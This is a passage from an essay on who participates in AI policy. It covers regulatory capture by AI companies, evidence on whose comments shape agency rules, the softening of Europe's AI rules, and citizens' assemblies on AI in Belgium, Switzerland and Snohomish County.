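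*Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?* (Yoder 2020) also documents large inequalities in who speaks at city council meetings in California and Texas. Making meetings easier to attend does not seem to reduce these inequalities much. When towns moved their planning meetings online, participants were still older than other local voters and more likely to own their homes.

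Local boards of this kind also deal with data centres. A homeowner who worries about noise and the value of her house is likely to speak. The board is less likely to hear from a renter across town whose electricity bill might rise, who has as good a reason to object, or from an electrician who supports the project because he hopes to work on it. The ballot measures of November 2026 avoided much of this problem, because every vote counted equally and the results were often lopsided. A board's decision after an evening of comments is weaker evidence of what a town wants.

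### Which AI questions people share an interest in

Almost nobody wants an AI system to cause a catastrophe. The question of whether a particular model would help someone make a biological weapon has a right answer, specialists are much more likely to find it, and very few people would gain from getting it wrong. This is about the strongest case for leaving the work to a minority. Most people can reasonably stay out of it, provided that the specialists don't all rely on the same tests and that someone watches those with money at stake.

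Whether to release the model is a less straightforward question, even though it concerns the same catastrophe. Suppose that releasing it now, instead of after another year of testing, adds a one-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies. For someone who values her life at $10 million, that risk costs $1,000. If having the model a year early is worth $200 to her, she should want the company to wait. An employee may value his life as highly and agree with her about every fact, but if his shares would gain $1 million from the early release and he considers only himself, he should want to release it now. People can share an interest in avoiding a disaster and still disagree about how much risk to take, because some of them gain more than others from taking it.

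One way to tell whether a dispute is about facts or interests is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts. Many disputes about AI shift from one kind to the other partway through. Whether a face recognition system makes more errors with dark-skinned people is a factual question, and a few competent researchers can settle it for everyone. But people who agree on the error rate may still disagree about whether the police should use the system, since someone whom officers rarely stop gets most of the benefit and little of the risk.

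On other issues, people's interests conflict from the start. If a company replaces its call-centre staff with AI, its customers may pay less and its shareholders may earn more, but the staff lose their jobs. Strong copyright protection moves money from AI developers to authors, and may make AI products more expensive for users. A new data centre can bring tax revenue to a town while raising electricity bills for people in the next county, who get none of that revenue. More research could show how large these gains and losses are, but not whose should count for more.

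The swing voter's curse is a poor reason to abstain on questions like these. A call-centre worker who knows little about AI does not help herself by leaving employment policy to better-informed people who would gain from automating her job. She may even have a reason to vote without learning much. The students in the laboratory knew nothing about the jar, but they knew which way the computer voted and could cancel its vote with their own. A voter who knows that a lobby always backs light regulation could likewise vote against its candidates and leave better-informed people to decide the election.

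An uninformed voter would have found it hard in practice to cancel the AI super PACs' influence. Their adverts mostly avoided mentioning AI, so she would first have had to become informed about who was paying for what. Publishing each candidate's sponsors in a form that people can read in a minute would help her more than a long explanation of how AI models work.

People in the engaged minority also have an incentive to present what they want as being in everyone's interest. A developer can say that fast progress will cure diseases for everyone, and a campaigner can say that a pause would protect everyone. Both may be sincere, and either could be right. But an official who hears only from them may not realise that the call-centre worker would object to both, perhaps because she wants help with retraining whether development is fast or slow.

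### Who is over-represented in AI policy

There is little data on who makes up the engaged minority in AI. The best data comes from the consultations that Aaronson and Moreno studied. In Colombia's, for example, academics wrote more than half of the comments. Academics are well suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, but they are a poor sample of the people who might lose a job to it, and most of them have probably never had an automated system stop their welfare payments.

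The money in AI politics comes from an even smaller group, since wealthy people from the technology industry help to fund both of the main super PAC networks. The networks disagree about regulation, which probably makes each side more careful with its facts, but this does not guarantee that either will raise the issues that matter most to people outside the industry. Both could be satisfied with a law that covered the testing of advanced models but not wages or electricity bills.

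The employees who signed the public letter calling for slower development are a more encouraging case, because they appear to have argued against their own financial interest. Even so, people at the leading AI companies can tell legislators a great deal about the models' dangers but much less about how a benefits office uses them.

The evidence from schools comes from elections with much higher participation than AI policy has had. About one adult in eight voted in California's odd-year school elections, whereas the American consultation on downloadable models drew about one comment for every million residents. A group that small could be far less representative than the voters in any school election, and the modest effects that Gersen and Berry found may not hold for AI policy. But officials do not have to follow the majority of comments, and they may take notice of a single good one from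 a benefits claimant, just as Australia's government took notice of one anonymous submission.

Officials can correct for some of the imbalance if they know who is missing. They could ask commenters what work they do and whether an AI system has made decisions about them, compare the answers with census figures, and approach the groups that did not reply. Choosing participants by lottery would go further, because it does not depend on who volunteers. But counting commenters would not be enough to balance the influence of companies, because a company may submit only one comment out of hundreds and still pay staff to follow the rule through every later draft.

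## How industry gains influence over regulators when few are watching

A company pays staff to follow a rule through every draft because the rule could cost it a great deal. Most other people have only a few dollars at stake, so they ignore the drafts, even if their combined stake is larger than the company's. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot to lose tend to win such contests.

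Suppose a rule requiring outside tests of advanced AI models would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $2 billion to the public, or about $6 to each of 340 million Americans. The public's gain is four times the companies' loss. Yet any one of the companies would profit from spending $5 million to fight the rule if that cut the rule's chances by more than 5 percentage points. Americans could raise 68 times as much by giving a dollar each, but each of them would benefit from the rule whether or not they gave. Downs explained why people don't learn about such a rule. Olson added that people who know about it and want it still have a reason to let others do the work.

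Large groups can get around this by offering members benefits that non-members can't get, as American farm organisations did with insurance. A campaign for AI safety has few such benefits to offer. It relies on volunteers who care about the cause and on donors, who may switch to a different cause.

### Which rules companies can win quietly

In 1971 another economist, George Stigler, argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly serves them. He was thinking of rules that keep out competitors, such as the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, supposedly to protect the roads. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed most directly with railways, and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

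Most specialists seem to worry that industry influence will produce weak AI regulation or none. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared this outcome, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Some people do expect the largest AI companies to behave like the railways and support expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes this as raising rivals' costs.

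Groups other than AI companies also have reason to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and other well-organised professions. They might press a regulator to block useful products and say this protects the public.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Three of the examples below are about AI, and the fourth is a standard one from American politics.

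| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics: copyright rules for AI training | Entrepreneurial politics: compulsory outside testing of AI models |
| Many people pay | Client politics: federal land and faster permits for data centres | Majoritarian politics: Social Security pensions |

Copyright sets two organised sides, authors and developers, against each other, so each has a reason to expose the other's bad arguments. An industry wins much more easily in client politics, where the people who bear the costs hardly notice them. A policy's category depends on the costs and benefits that people perceive, so it can change. Help for data centres looked like client politics until residents connected it with their electricity bills.

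A testing rule is the hardest to pass because the people it would protect are unorganised, while the companies that would pay for it are organised. Passing one usually takes a scandal and a politician or campaigner who knows how to use it. Wilson thought the resulting agency would still be in a weak position. *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, part of a study of public pressure campaigns, quotes his warning that the agency's supporters may lose interest, "leaving it to confront a hostile interest group alone and unprotected". An engaged minority might therefore win a law during a few months of public anger, then have to defend it for decades without wider public support.

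### Four ways to influence a regulator

Experts in 13 of the 17 interviews named direct advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners, as a way industry gains influence. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. Senior European Commission officials held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with industry. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

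That is much less than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on the midterms, but lobbying totals leave a lot out. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) found that exceptions in the American disclosure law let many powerful advocates classify their dealings with agencies as legal work, so citizens who check the lobbying register won't see those dealings.

Regulators also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. In nine interviews, experts said companies exploited this dependence, usually by withholding information. One cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than about earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details,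 where they have far more data, and compared this to debating strategy with the military.

Companies can also influence which questions officials ask. Experts mentioned this channel in 15 interviews, more than any other. An official who hears every week that regulation would let China win may start by asking how to avoid slowing anyone down. A company that publishes its own safety policy before legislators have written anything gives them a draft to copy. This may be helpful if the policy is good, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, but the company has still chosen what the law will cover.

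The third channel is the movement of staff between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Neither case shows that anyone did a favour in return for a job. But officials can go easy on a company they might like to work for, even without a corrupt bargain. There is better evidence of this from the American patent office, where Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

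Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook. Seven interviews covered status, including politicians' wish to be close to famous chief executives and the claim that only people who build AI understand it. Academics are exposed too, because many depend on companies for funding or computing power. One researcher asked a small group of corporate critics at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. But none of the experts thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some had with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. This kind of influence is probably the hardest to prevent, because officials can't disclose an outlook they don't know they have adopted.

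*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of influence and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were shaping how people think and talk about AI, and evading or stretching existing laws. Companies and governments most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The count shows that reporters see a great deal of this behaviour, but the researchers say they did not try to measure how far capture has gone. Some of the behaviour counted may also not be capture, since a company can break a privacy law without influencing whoever enforces it.

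### Whose comments change American rules

American agencies publish both the draft and the final version of a rule, so researchers can compare what commenters asked for with what they got. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, did this for over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. This suggests that businesses benefit when others don't comment.

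In a much larger study that looked directly at money, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments on rules that seven agencies proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. They identified more than 6,000 organisations among the commenters and estimated each one's wealth. They measured a comment's success by whether its wording reappeared in the preamble to the final rule, where the agency explains its decisions.

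Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more likely to succeed when they did, while organisations with more members did no better. Much of the advantage seems to come from legal and technical skill. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of it. This is fairly good news for a small group of critics, who could never match the industry's donations but might be able to find a few excellent lawyers.

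Wording in a preamble is an imperfect measure, however, because agencies often discuss a comment in order to reject it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times that agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court, and they often cite well-resourced groups whose requests they turn down. Carpenter and colleagues may therefore have counted some rejected requests as successes.

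Companies seem to gain most before the public has seen a draft. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker of more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Firms' positions matched the proposed text 64 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for ordinary investors. After adjusting for which questions each writer answered, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with a proposal. Among provisions the commission went on to adopt, their advantage was only 1.2 points.

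Ordinary investors got their way mostly when the commission dropped a provision. In those cases, they were about 7 points more likely than average to agree with the outcome. This fits Lippmann's view that the public can stop a policy but does not write the alternative. It gives an engaged minority some reason to organise mass objections to a bad AI rule, but this tactic is much less useful for getting a good rule onto the agenda.

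Before an agency publishes anything, outsiders often do not know there is something to object to. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* examines off-the-record conversations at this stage, in which groups can try to shape a proposal or keep a subject off the agenda. Kimberly Krawiec counted regulators' early meetings about the Volcker Rule, a part of Dodd-Frank that limits banks' own trading. Financial institutions or their representatives accounted for 93.1 percent of those meetings, according to the legal review site Jotwell.

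Small companies can be shut out as well. Dodd-Frank also led to limits on debit card fees, and although small banks were exempt, they feared that the limits would push down their fees too. Federal Reserve officials held several individual meetings with large banks while developing the rule but none with a small bank, and they did not adopt the small banks' main suggestion. Carpenter and colleagues can't show that the meetings were the reason. Most people who might want to discuss an AI rule have far less money and expertise than a small bank, so they may find it even harder to get a meeting.

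The White House also reviews important rules, and outsiders can lobby officials there in meetings. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found that regulated industries supplied 65 percent of the people at these meetings and public interest groups only 12 percent. A rule was 29 percent more likely to change if outsiders had met officials about it. But lobbyists probably ask for meetings about the rules most open to change, so the meetings may not have caused all of the difference.

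Not every change that agencies make can be credited to commenters. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke 29 environmental rulemakings into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report. Agencies revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. When obligations within the same rulemaking were compared, the difference was too uncertain to rely on, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had mentioned. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality lies mainly in who can find and challenge the right clause in a 200-page document.

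AI rulemaking partly follows this pattern. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so their results cover only commenters with the time to write at length. Businesses sent more of the analysed comments than any other group, but universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources in comments of equal length. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

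Tran and colleagues see little support here for the idea that companies capture AI policy by overwhelming officials with evidence in comments. This fits with the interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which only one expert mentioned such a tactic and nine said that companies withhold information. A developer's most valuable evidence is its internal test results, and it can leave those out of a public comment and mention the favourable ones in a meeting.

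### How Europe softened its AI rules

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months, with input from nearly a thousand participants. Birhane and colleagues say the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that developers, unlike other participants, got dedicated workshops with the drafters.

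The Commission presented the code as the work of independent experts in an open process, and the Act's legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta's refusal is evidence against the critics' simplest claim, that the industry wrote its own rules. But a company can object to a rule that is still weaker than the public would want. The changes between drafts are better evidence of the industry's influence. The final code concentrates on risks such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, which almost everyone wants to avoid, including the developers' own staff. Protections against discrimination fared worse, perhaps partly because discrimination mostly hurts people who were not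 among the thousand participants.

That same month, the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the rules on high-risk systems, including those that companies use to hire people or assess their credit. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that simpler rules would save businesses money without reducing protection. Birhane and colleagues say that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force.

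The standards were late, so the delay had a reasonable justification, but it also gave the companies much of what they had asked for. One expert in the interview study suspected that some companies might be slowing the work of standards bodies on purpose. If so, the industry helped create the reason for the delay. Testing this one person's suspicion would require records of who attended the standards meetings and what they asked for, which few outsiders follow.

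Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, traces the problem to the Act's original drafting, which he says gave industry groups and technical experts far more influence than people whom AI had harmed. He opens with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. Because of an algorithmic system, the tax authorities falsely accused her of childcare benefits fraud and ordered her to repay €30,000. His article is an opinion piece and somewhat overstates its case, since the Act did give people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. But a company's test results don't reveal cases like Manuputty's, and Dewey thought experts would lack this sort of knowledge.

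### Objections that officials record and set aside

Inviting people like Manuputty to a consultation may not be enough. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that public agencies have become very good at documenting what people say about AI without letting it limit what the agencies do. They call this the legibility trap. An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded, and it decides beforehand what to record, such as attendance, themes or suggested improvements. A demand not to use the system doesn't fit those categories, so it tends to be left out or recorded as a milder concern.

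Pandey and Saxena compared 22 documents from three American cases. In one, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program that scores the risk of child mistreatment when somebody calls its hotline. The county said community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project. It named staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants, but no families whose data the program would use. Affected families who spoke to other researchers objected that the program treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The official documents cover accuracy and data ownership but do not record the county considering or rejecting that objection.

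Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or city council approval. At a 2020 hearing, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. A council member replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for "exigent circumstances" and let the police define them.

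The Allegheny case supports the argument well, because the main objection is missing from the record. The Detroit case is less clear, because the council heard Petty and voted the other way, and losing a vote is different from having an objection filtered out. Some residents presumably wanted the cameras. The exception in the ordinance is more worrying, since it lets the police avoid the next vote.

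Oakland in California did better. Since 2016 the city has had a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. Its council must consider the commission's advice before approving surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions, all of which came from years of local organising:

- The law allowed a binding refusal before any particular consultation began.
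- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, and residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report every year.

Even so, the volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents that the commission had requested.

### What it takes to prove capture

Critics can easily blame regulatory capture for any rule they dislike. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that a rule suits an industry is not enough.

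The public interest is hard to establish for AI. The experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 goals for regulation. Most of them did not think that American AI policy had been captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. Downing and colleagues are equally careful about the SEC, since an agency may agree with firms for good reasons. The European delay clearly moved policy towards what the industry wanted and had asked for. Whether the delay harmed the public is much less certain, because enforcing rules before the standards exist could also go badly.

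Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them. Critics who confuse the two may help abolish an agency that still does some good.

Refusing to talk to companies wouldn't solve the problem either, because regulators need to learn from them how they train their models and what a test would cost. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. The danger is having no second source. If a company tells an official that a $5 million test would cost $50 million, she can do little to challenge the figure without an independent estimate.

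Regulators also have ways to resist. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Rachel Augustine Potter, who found that agencies facing pressure from interest groups write more complicated proposals and allow less time for comments. This may frustrate lobbyists, but it must be even harder on a small campaign group with one lawyer. But the same discussion also covers research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A letter about AI hiring software signed by a union, a disability charity and a small-business association may therefore have more influence than three separate letters.

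Agencies were more likely to discuss environmental justice in their rules when more people raised it in comments, according to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from the same study of pressure campaigns that quotes Wilson. Love's findings are a reason to check whether the substance of those rules changed too.

In one well-known case, an official held out against a company before most of the public had heard of its product. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of its safety was too weak and kept asking for more. The firm pressed her repeatedly and complained to her superiors, who supported her. She then came across a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. Thalidomide had still not gone on sale in the United States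 when doctors abroad connected it with severe birth defects in late 1961.

Kelsey was stubborn and able, but she also had the legal power to hold up the application until the firm showed that the drug was safe. As in Oakland, the side that wanted to go ahead had to make the case. She also had evidence that the firm did not control. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, list independent information, the ability to organise and a separation of powers as three things outsiders need to challenge AI companies.

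Under California's and New York's laws on advanced AI models, a developer can release a model without first persuading anyone in government that it is safe, so no official is in Kelsey's position. An official who has doubts must look for the evidence herself, and most of it is in the developer's files.

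## Citizens' assemblies as a substitute for mass participation

Industry does well in meetings with regulators partly because it pays people to attend them. A citizens' assembly also pays its participants, a few dozen residents whom the organisers choose by lottery. They hear evidence on a question, discuss it over several days and make recommendations. If they resemble the wider population, they can give officials an idea of what most people would want if they had time to study the subject. They might include a call-centre worker or a benefits claimant who would never answer a consultation.

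A citizens' assembly can supply the judgement that oversight needs but little else, because its members depend on organisers and speakers for information and can seldom penalise anyone who ignores them.

### From the letter to the vote

Organisers usually post thousands of letters to random addresses. People willing to take part reply and answer a few questions about themselves, and the organisers draw the members from these volunteers. Volunteers tend to include too many graduates, so organisers set quotas on education, age, sex and other traits. For example, a panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women.

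Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of a place. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten must have four graduates and six other people. Each graduate has a 5 percent chance of a place (4 in 80), and everyone else has a 30 percent chance (6 in 20). Without quotas, each volunteer would have a 10 percent chance.

It is hard to find even one panel that satisfies six or seven quotas at once. Older software picked members one by one and did not control anyone's overall chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used program on ten real pools of volunteers and found that in nine of them it gave some people almost no chance. In one pool, 312 people volunteered for 35 places. The average chance was 11.2 percent, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.32 percent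 or less.

Their own program finds a set of panels that each meet every quota. It then gives each panel a probability, making the lowest chance any volunteer has of being picked as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel using those probabilities. In the pool of 312, this raised the lowest chance to 6.7 percent.

The members usually spend the first day or two listening to experts and questioning them. Facilitators then run small-group discussions and try to stop confident people from dominating. In Snohomish County, Washington state, organisers moved people between tables of eight and had them explain their ideas to one other person before raising them in a group, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Members then draft recommendations and vote on them.

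### Who accepts the invitation

A draw that gives every volunteer an equal chance can still underrepresent disengaged people, because fewer of them volunteer. Suppose 20 percent of the population is engaged in politics, and 15 percent of engaged people accept an invitation, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. If the organisers send 10,000 letters, 2,000 reach engaged people, of whom 300 accept, while the other 8,000 produce only 160 volunteers. Engaged people therefore make up 65 percent of the pool, and a draw without quotas would give them about 26 of 40 places, compared with 8 if places matched their share of the population.

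The overall acceptance rate of 4.6 percent in this example is realistic. A Belgian assembly on AI in 2024 got 1,170 acceptances from 16,200 letters, or 7.2 percent (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). A Swiss one in 2025 got 177 from 7,000, or 2.5 percent (AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). These rates don't show how many of the volunteers were already engaged, but they are low enough that the pool could be heavily skewed toward people who were.

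Quotas on age and sex would not help if engaged people are equally common across ages and sexes. Even a quota on education helps little. Suppose graduates are 40 percent of the population, and 30 percent of them are engaged, compared with about 13 percent of non-graduates. Graduates would fill 51 percent of the volunteer pool. A quota would reduce their share of the panel to 40 percent, but engaged people would still fill about 63 percent of it, because most of the non-graduates who volunteer are engaged too.

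The Swiss assembly seems to have had this problem. About 44 percent of the people who answered its initial survey had a university-level education, as did 49 percent of the volunteers. The draw lowered the share to 37.5 percent among the 40 members. But the organisers report that the members showed "strong civic engagement" and voted regularly in Switzerland's frequent referendums. The organisers had balanced the group by education and politics, among other things, but not by civic engagement.

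Organisers could set a quota for engagement itself. In the example above, they would draw 8 members from the 300 engaged volunteers and 32 from the other 160, so an engaged volunteer's chance of a place would be less than 3 percent and a disengaged volunteer's would be 20 percent. This would be a large improvement, but volunteers could raise their chances by falsely claiming to ignore politics. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) covers how to design draws that resist such lies. Even the truly disengaged volunteers would be unusual among disengaged people, because they agreed to give up three weekends for politics.

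Random selection can also miss small groups. If an algorithm has wrongly stopped the benefits of 1 percent of the population, a random panel of 40 would include none of those people about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴⁰). Quotas cover only the traits that organisers think to ask about, and not always combinations of them. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may still have too few young women. An assembly that needs to hear from people harmed by an algorithm should therefore call some as witnesses rather than rely on the lottery to select them.

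Money and practical help can bring in people who would otherwise refuse. The Belgian organisers sent half of their letters to poorer people, because they are less likely to accept. They paid each member €320 for six days and provided childcare, as well as hotel rooms for those who lived far away. Ten of the 60 members had not gone beyond lower secondary school, fairly close to the 13 expected in a representative sample. Only three members dropped out.

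Members of the citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, received $500 for about 40 hours, less than the state's minimum wage. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents deliberating there, but Barrett and Greene report that 32 turned up on the first day and 29 took part in the final votes. Losing more than a quarter of a balanced panel could easily unbalance it, especially if the people who left had less free time or less interest in politics.

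### What three assemblies on AI recommended

| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Snohomish County, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members drawn | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Length | 6 days | 4 days | 6 days |
| Who organised it | National government | University researchers | Non-profit group, for the county council |
| Result | 9 key messages | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations |

Belgium held its assembly during its rotating presidency of the EU's Council. The organisers asked for a broad vision of how AI should develop in Europe and steered members away from recommending specific actions, partly because technical advice might soon be outdated. The members approved nine messages almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, people to keep final responsibility in medicine and war, and Europe to avoid depending on a few powerful companies.

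The government held a ceremony on 25 May 2024 at which officials, companies and civil society groups responded. The EU had given its AI Act final approval four days earlier, so the members were too late to influence the most important European law on the subject. Belgium held a national election two weeks after the ceremony. The members had asked for someone to follow up on their work, but their vision was so general that it would be hard to accuse any later government of rejecting it.

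The Swiss members chose their own priorities and were more specific. They proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit how people and companies use it, a label for human-made work, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. EPFL, which organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, describes the proposals as a basis for further debate, so Swiss politicians could ignore them without breaking a promise.

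Snohomish County's council asked a citizens' assembly how the county itself should use AI. Reporters had used public records to show how officials in Everett, a city in the county, were using ChatGPT. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, quotes the lead organiser as saying that this reporting prompted the assembly. A recommendation needed 80 percent support, or 24 of the 29 members, to pass. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations. All the members agreed that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. The assembly also wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, let them appeal against harmful decisions, audit its systems, and set up an oversight board that includes residents.

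The Snohomish County Council was expected to say which of the assembly's proposals it would adopt and why it was leaving out the others (The Herald, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, 2026). It recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, 2026). One member, Jared Mead, had said that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed the recommendations away.

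Snohomish County's design is the most promising of the three. The members answered a narrow question, made recommendations specific enough for residents to check, and sent them to officials who had the power to adopt them. But a county can only decide how it uses AI itself, so the members could not affect how an AI company trains or tests a model.

### Exercises that AI companies run themselves

AI companies have also asked samples of the public for advice. Hélène Landemore reviews several of these exercises in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She is a political theorist at Yale and one of the best-known advocates of citizens' assemblies, and she advised OpenAI on one of its projects.

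In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit partner collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained an experimental model on them. The model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. But the new principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 were written by a small internal team, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input, but Landemore says the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, then held two smaller rounds about generative AI.

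None of these exercises bound the company. A company that chooses the question, pays for the discussion and decides what to do with the answers is closer to doing market research than oversight, although the results may well improve its products.

Democracy Without Borders describes an older proposal that would go much further. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that a global citizens' assembly should replace the appointed board that controls OpenAI, or sit alongside it. That would give an assembly real power over a developer. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. A board chosen by lottery might find it even harder to resist pressure from staff and investors.

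### Can members speak for people who stayed at home?

Landemore argued in a 2020 book that elections favour people who are wealthy, confident and ambitious, while a lottery gives everybody the same chance of power. She also argues that a varied group often solves problems better than a group of similar experts, because its members are less likely to share blind spots. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI specialists all learn from the same few people.

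However, an equal chance of serving means very little in a large country. If the United States held 100 assemblies a year with 40 members each, fewer than one adult in a thousand would serve over 50 years, and nearly everyone would live under recommendations made by other people.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies power because their members stop thinking like the public they were chosen to represent. The members of a well-chosen assembly start with roughly the public's views, but some change their minds after studying the subject for several weekends, which is the purpose of the assembly. In Belgium, for example, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. The rest of the population has not heard the evidence, so officials who ask it to accept the results are asking it to defer blindly. A citizen can't even assume she would have agreed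 with the majority, since some members who heard the same evidence did not.

Defenders of assemblies reply that people already defer blindly to legislators, most of whose votes they never hear about. Lafont answers that voters can remove a legislator, while assembly members go home without facing an election. This is a good answer when voters are paying attention, but it is less convincing if most have disengaged, because they can't punish a legislator for something they don't know she did. Even so, a latent public that suddenly takes an interest can vote her out, whereas it has no comparable power over an assembly.

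Defenders also point to juries, which decide serious matters on everyone else's behalf. But a jury applies a law that elected legislators wrote to the facts of one case, whereas an assembly on AI would help decide what the law should be.

The best reply is to limit assemblies to giving advice. If a legislature or a referendum makes the decision, people who stayed at home can still reject that advice. Lafont herself supports assemblies in roughly this role. She thinks they can help citizens challenge existing policy and can draw attention early to issues the public has not yet considered. The second use suits AI well. But an assembly meant to start a public debate cannot fully replace one, so her version still relies on the wider public to respond.

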